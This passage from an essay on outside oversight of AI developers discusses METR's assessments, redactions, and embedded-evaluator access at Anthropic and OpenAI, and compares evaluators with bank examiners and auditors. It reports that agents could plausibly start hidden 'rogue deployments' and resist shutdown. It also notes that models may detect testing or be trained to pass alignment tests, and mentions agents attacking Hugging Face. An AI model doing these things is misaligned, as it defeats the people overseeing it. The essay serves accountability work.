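METR, the non-profit that is also investigating Anthropic's break-ins, has come closest to a broad outside assessment of AI developers. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) covers a pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, with an assessment window of 16 February to 16 March. METR examined whether the agents that these companies use internally could start a "rogue deployment", a set of agents that runs without human knowledge or permission.

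METR tested the companies' most capable internal models and could read their chain of thought, the intermediate reasoning a model writes before it answers. It also received non-public information about how the companies used and monitored their agents. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) concludes that the agents plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small rogue deployment, but could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation by the company or kept it running against a determined effort to shut it down. METR expected sturdier rogue deployments to become much more plausible within months.

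Each company received a private report and then decided which non-public evidence METR could disclose. According to Backlist's *METR’s first Frontier Risk Report*, a repost of METR's own summary, the companies had no editorial control over the public report. METR adds that the companies redacted nothing important to its conclusions, except where the report notes otherwise. A reader can therefore learn where the public evidence is incomplete.

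The pilot did well on access and freedom to publish, with some limits. METR could assess only companies that agreed to take part, and it depended on them for some facts. For example, its confidence that people could monitor the models' reasoning rested partly on the companies' statements that they had not deliberately trained that reasoning to look legible. A bank examiner would ask for the files instead of relying on such statements. METR itself said the findings would go out of date quickly, so a report about agents in March is weak evidence about agents in December.

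METR argues that assessing a whole company at regular intervals is more promising than the usual practice of testing one model just before release. Apollo Research, which also evaluates AI models, points out in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that the agents that attacked Hugging Face came from a much earlier stage of development, so no test of a finished model could have caught the problem. Some models can also tell when they are being tested, and a company's procedures may matter as much as the model itself.

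In October 2026, METR published a proposal for keeping the public better informed about loss-of-control risks while companies are still developing their models. Loss of control means that people can no longer correct or stop an AI system. A month later, OpenAI announced plans for two assessments by METR. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the announcement at length. In one assessment, METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far. Reinforcement learning is a form of training that rewards a model for good results. METR can sample versions of the model saved during training and read records of its behaviour, and it sets its own priorities within the agreed limits.

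This lets an outside body look at a model long before customers can use it. But the first phase focuses on a single training run, and finding no problem there would be weak evidence about OpenAI's other models. OpenAI has agreed only preliminarily to the second assessment, which concerns its monitoring.

### Vetoes and redactions

Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* under terms that let Anthropic veto the review or redact any part of it. Anthropic redacted nothing, and its feedback led only to minor changes that didn't affect the conclusions. But the reviewers saw only the company's internal risk report, so they could judge its reasoning but not check the underlying facts.

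For its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR had much better access and examined how far AI was speeding up the company's own research. METR could state its main conclusions about risk freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. It also reported that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that Anthropic's researchers were uncertain about it too.

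So the review with the worst formal terms had nothing redacted, while readers of the deeper one have to take most of its argument on trust. Anthropic's reason for the redactions is plausible, since describing how a company speeds up its research would help competitors do the same. But a company could give the same kind of reason to hide something embarrassing, and readers can't tell whether it is doing so without seeing the evidence. That is why it is valuable for METR to have the right to say that the redactions affected important evidence.

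A veto does harm mainly by keeping some reports unpublished. Suppose a company asks three evaluators to look for a problem, each with a 70% chance of finding it, and publishes only the most favourable report. If the problem exists, there is a 66% chance that at least one of the three misses it (1 − 0.7³). If one company in five has a problem, as assumed earlier, a company with a clean report still has a 14% chance of having one, compared with 7% if it had hired a single evaluator and published the report whatever the result. Companies could prevent this by announcing every assessment before it starts, so that outsiders would notice a missing report.

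### The pledge of employee-like access

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* for every leading AI company to give a team of outside evaluators, such as METR, continuing access like that of an employee. The evaluators would check whether the company follows its safety practices, report incidents and help assess how it trains its models. Amodei cited the example of bank supervisors who work inside the banks they oversee, and committed Anthropic to providing this access whatever other companies did. Sam Altman of OpenAI made a similar pledge on 12 September.

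Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a METR team had begun to receive this access. Anthropic says it can't publish everything relevant to safety because some of it would help malicious actors or competitors, so it wants evaluators to see that information and publish reasoned conclusions. OpenAI started its own programme a month later, and its *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names four organisations: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire.

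The terms for METR at Anthropic come from a Ukrainian news article, *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026). Those for Apollo at OpenAI come from Mowshowitz, who quotes Apollo's announcement, and from NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI |
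|---|---|---|
| Team | Six people | Six people for four months |
| Contact with staff | Anthropic encourages staff to share information as they would with colleagues who work on alignment risks | Apollo can talk to pre-approved staff, and must involve OpenAI before a substantive conversation with anyone else |
| Redactions | Narrow categories fixed in advance, such as customer data and legally privileged material | Confidential information, including evidence for a conclusion, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable |
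| Comment on redactions | METR may say whether it thinks they are justified | Apollo may explain how they affect its conclusions |

Anthropic can't veto METR's publications under these terms. The categories of information it can redact are also much narrower than in the November assessment, which let it remove any non-public information. The new arrangement will deserve more trust if the narrower categories also apply to the most sensitive findings.

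OpenAI's programme is more restrictive than Altman's pledge. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four organisations seemed able to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that no standards for such assessments exist yet, that it expects to deepen the relationships, and that assessors can ask to speak to staff not on the approved list. Mowshowitz welcomes the programme because nobody forced OpenAI to start it, but concludes that it does not fulfil the pledge. That seems right, because an employee's ordinary access is not limited to approved colleagues.

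The assessments also differ considerably in scope. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of how well OpenAI's internal tests capture behaviours such as deception. Goodfire will study how models work internally, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, which Mowshowitz likens to contract work. Because the four evaluators examine different questions, none of them checks another's findings.

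### Employees who talk to evaluators

Staff can tell an evaluator what a company's documents leave out, such as a test that someone quietly dropped. Von Arx stresses that staff help evaluators find their blind spots.

Under OpenAI's rules, Apollo Research can't publish information based on conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it in another way. This protects OpenAI against rumours and mistakes, but it also makes what employees say hard to use as evidence. Suppose an engineer mentions that a monitor was off for a week. Apollo could look for the gap in the logs or ask OpenAI to confirm it. If OpenAI declined, Apollo could report the refusal and explain how it limited the conclusions, but readers might never learn that the monitor was off. Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls the right to explain such limits an essential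 part of the arrangement.

Employees also have to believe that talking to evaluators is safe. A company can have good reasons to punish leaks, but it can also label an unwelcome conversation a leak. If it dismissed an engineer after he spoke to an evaluator, his colleagues might say less, even if he really had broken a rule. A company that wants its staff to talk should put in writing what they may share with evaluators and have someone outside their management settle disputes. California's SB 53 protects some whistleblowers, but employees would need to know whether it covers conversations with private organisations such as METR and Apollo.

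### Whether METR is a meaningful check

The sharpest criticism of Amodei's pledge appeared within days. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) answers "No" and gives four main reasons.

The first is social. METR disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre, Constellation, with some of those employees. Gyges argues that METR would probably have to withdraw from assessing Anthropic if it followed the independence rules for accountants, which would treat a close personal relationship with the people under audit as a conflict.

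Money is another concern. METR refuses cash from AI companies for its services but accepts free use of their models, which can be worth millions of dollars. Gyges also traces $10 million of METR's funding to a programme at the RAND Corporation, a research institute. That programme received its money from Coefficient Giving, a large philanthropic organisation whose main funders are investors in Anthropic. Gyges suspects the money was always likely to reach METR but concedes that this is unproven.

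METR also had only about 35 employees, while Anthropic had thousands. And Anthropic can end the access at any time, so evaluators know they could lose it by being difficult.

Examiners are always heavily outnumbered. Six people can't watch everything Anthropic does, but they can still deter the company if it can't predict where they will look. METR's *Updates* reports about $71 million in commitments raised in the six months to August 2026, so METR could do without cash from any AI company, though it would still need their models and data. Staff numbers may limit METR more than money does. Haggstrom's *The situation we are in* quotes a statement that METR and similar organisations feel "woefully under-resourced" for the scale and pace of AI development.

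Gyges goes too far in calling the comparison with banking a malicious lie. Amodei was right to cite banking as a precedent for placing outsiders inside a company, although he left out that a bank can't make its examiners leave. METR has also published findings awkward for its hosts. NPR reports that METR's assessment of Anthropic's research prompted calls for new regulation. Such findings are credible despite the social ties, because a friendly evaluator has little reason to exaggerate a danger. The ties are a better reason to doubt METR when it reports no problems.

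The objection about revocable access is much harder to answer. Expelling METR after such a public announcement would embarrass Anthropic somewhat, but Anthropic has accepted criticism before, when it withdrew its promise to pause in February 2026. METR also did not always aim for this role. An earlier statement, excerpted in *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, explained that METR had not meant to claim to have audited anything or provided meaningful oversight, and that its priority was the science of evaluation.

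AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, offers a standard for judging all these organisations. It asks that evaluators keep full editorial control and disclose conflicts of interest. It also asks that AI companies not own or govern evaluators, do other significant business with them, or make any payment depend on what they find. METR's refusal of cash helps it meet these conditions. Accenture, which Anthropic also uses as an evaluator, appears to fall short, because in December 2025 it announced a large partnership to sell services based on Claude.

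Trust also depends on who is reading. Curi (2026) reports in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* that critics have attacked some evaluators for their close ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to use evidence to do the most good and has long funded work on AI risk. These critics may suspect evaluators of exaggerating the danger, whereas Gyges suspects them of going easy on Anthropic. Publishing the evidence would help answer both suspicions.

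### Publishing evidence before auditing

Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but writes in her own name, doubts that anyone is ready to audit AI companies for the risk of losing control of AI. An auditor compares a claim with a standard, but Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that the companies' claims about this risk are too vague to verify or disprove, and that researchers have no settled way to measure whether a model would try to undermine human control. For instance, companies report good results on alignment tests, but it is hard to tell whether training simply taught the models to pass them.

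She would therefore have outside investigators work more like scientists, by forming hypotheses, looking for evidence and publishing as much of it as possible. Readers would still have to trust that the investigators were not lying, but they could form their own view of what the evidence means. Cotra expects three benefits:

- Companies could copy safety methods from one another. They find it legally and socially difficult to share details in private, so they learn mostly from what others publish.
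- Outside scientists could help to set standards. They would suffer from a catastrophe like everyone else but gain less than company employees from faster progress.
- Readers could judge the evaluators. If an evaluator publishes only a verdict, nobody can tell whether the investigation was any good, and a company can safely choose a friendly one.

This raises both d and h in the earlier formula, because outside experts may find a problem the evaluator missed and can notice when a report understates one.

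The redactions in METR's November assessment show how difficult this is. Cotra wants competitors to learn from published evidence, but Anthropic withheld evidence to prevent that. A company might agree to publish how it monitors its agents but not how it speeds up its research, even though outsiders need to know about both. Cotra accepts that some redactions are unavoidable. For example, METR's report on the Hugging Face incident explained its methods but left out its prompts and code.

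Her argument applies best to questions about what advanced models might do. Auditors don't need a new science to check simpler claims, such as whether the shop's gate was on last Tuesday or whether a developer reviewed the warnings its monitor raised. Audits of these claims could start now, and they would give companies a reason to make more of their claims precise.

### Bank examiners and financial auditors

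Amodei's comparison with banking and Gyges's with accounting involve two quite different kinds of oversight:

| | US bank examiner | Financial auditor | METR at Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the overseer | A government agency | The audited company, usually through a committee of its board | Anthropic |
| Who pays | The agency, partly from compulsory fees on banks | The audited company | Donors, though AI companies supply access and tokens |
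| Basis for access | Law | Contract, backed by law | Agreement |
| Agreed standard | Rules on capital and other matters, plus judgement | Accounting standards | None yet for loss of control |
| What the public sees | Very little | A short opinion on the accounts | Full reports, apart from redactions |
| Result of a bad finding | Orders, fines or limits on business | Alarm among investors and lenders | Publicity |

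METR publishes more of its findings than either of them but has less power. Bank examiners have legal power, but most of what they find is confidential. When Silicon Valley Bank failed in March 2023, it had 31 unresolved warnings from its supervisors, about three times the average for similar banks. The Federal Reserve's own *Review of the Federal Reserve's Supervision and Regulation of Silicon Valley Bank* (2023) concluded that supervisors had not done enough to make the bank fix its problems. Depositors couldn't react to the warnings because they didn't know about them. Legal power therefore doesn't guarantee action, and secrecy makes it hard for the public to notice when an overseer waits too long to act.

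Financial auditors depend on their clients for fees, much as the Gujarat auditors did under the old system. The energy company Enron also paid its auditor large consulting fees. After Enron collapsed, Congress limited such consulting in 2002 and created a board to inspect the auditors of listed companies. Those inspections work somewhat like back-checks. The law reduced the conflict of interest but didn't remove it, because the client still chooses and pays the auditor.

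An auditor can't fine anyone, but companies that sell shares to the public need audited accounts, so an auditor's refusal to approve them is expensive. AI evaluators could gain power in the same way if customers, insurers or regulators required a satisfactory assessment before a company released a model or used it internally. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that embedded evaluations may achieve little if their findings have little influence on a company's decisions. The White House accord sets a deadline for engaging an auditor but doesn't make a release depend on the auditor's opinion.

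For now, evaluators mostly have to persuade people who do hold power. In September 2026 METR's president stressed to a US Senate subcommittee that policymakers need reliable facts about what AI systems have actually done (Painter, 2026, *Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents*). A legislature that wanted more than testimony could combine the better parts of these models by giving evaluators a legal right of access, paying them from a compulsory fee on developers, and having a second team repeat part of each assessment. It should also let evaluators disclose when a developer refuses them access, so that the public could learn about the warnings before a failure.
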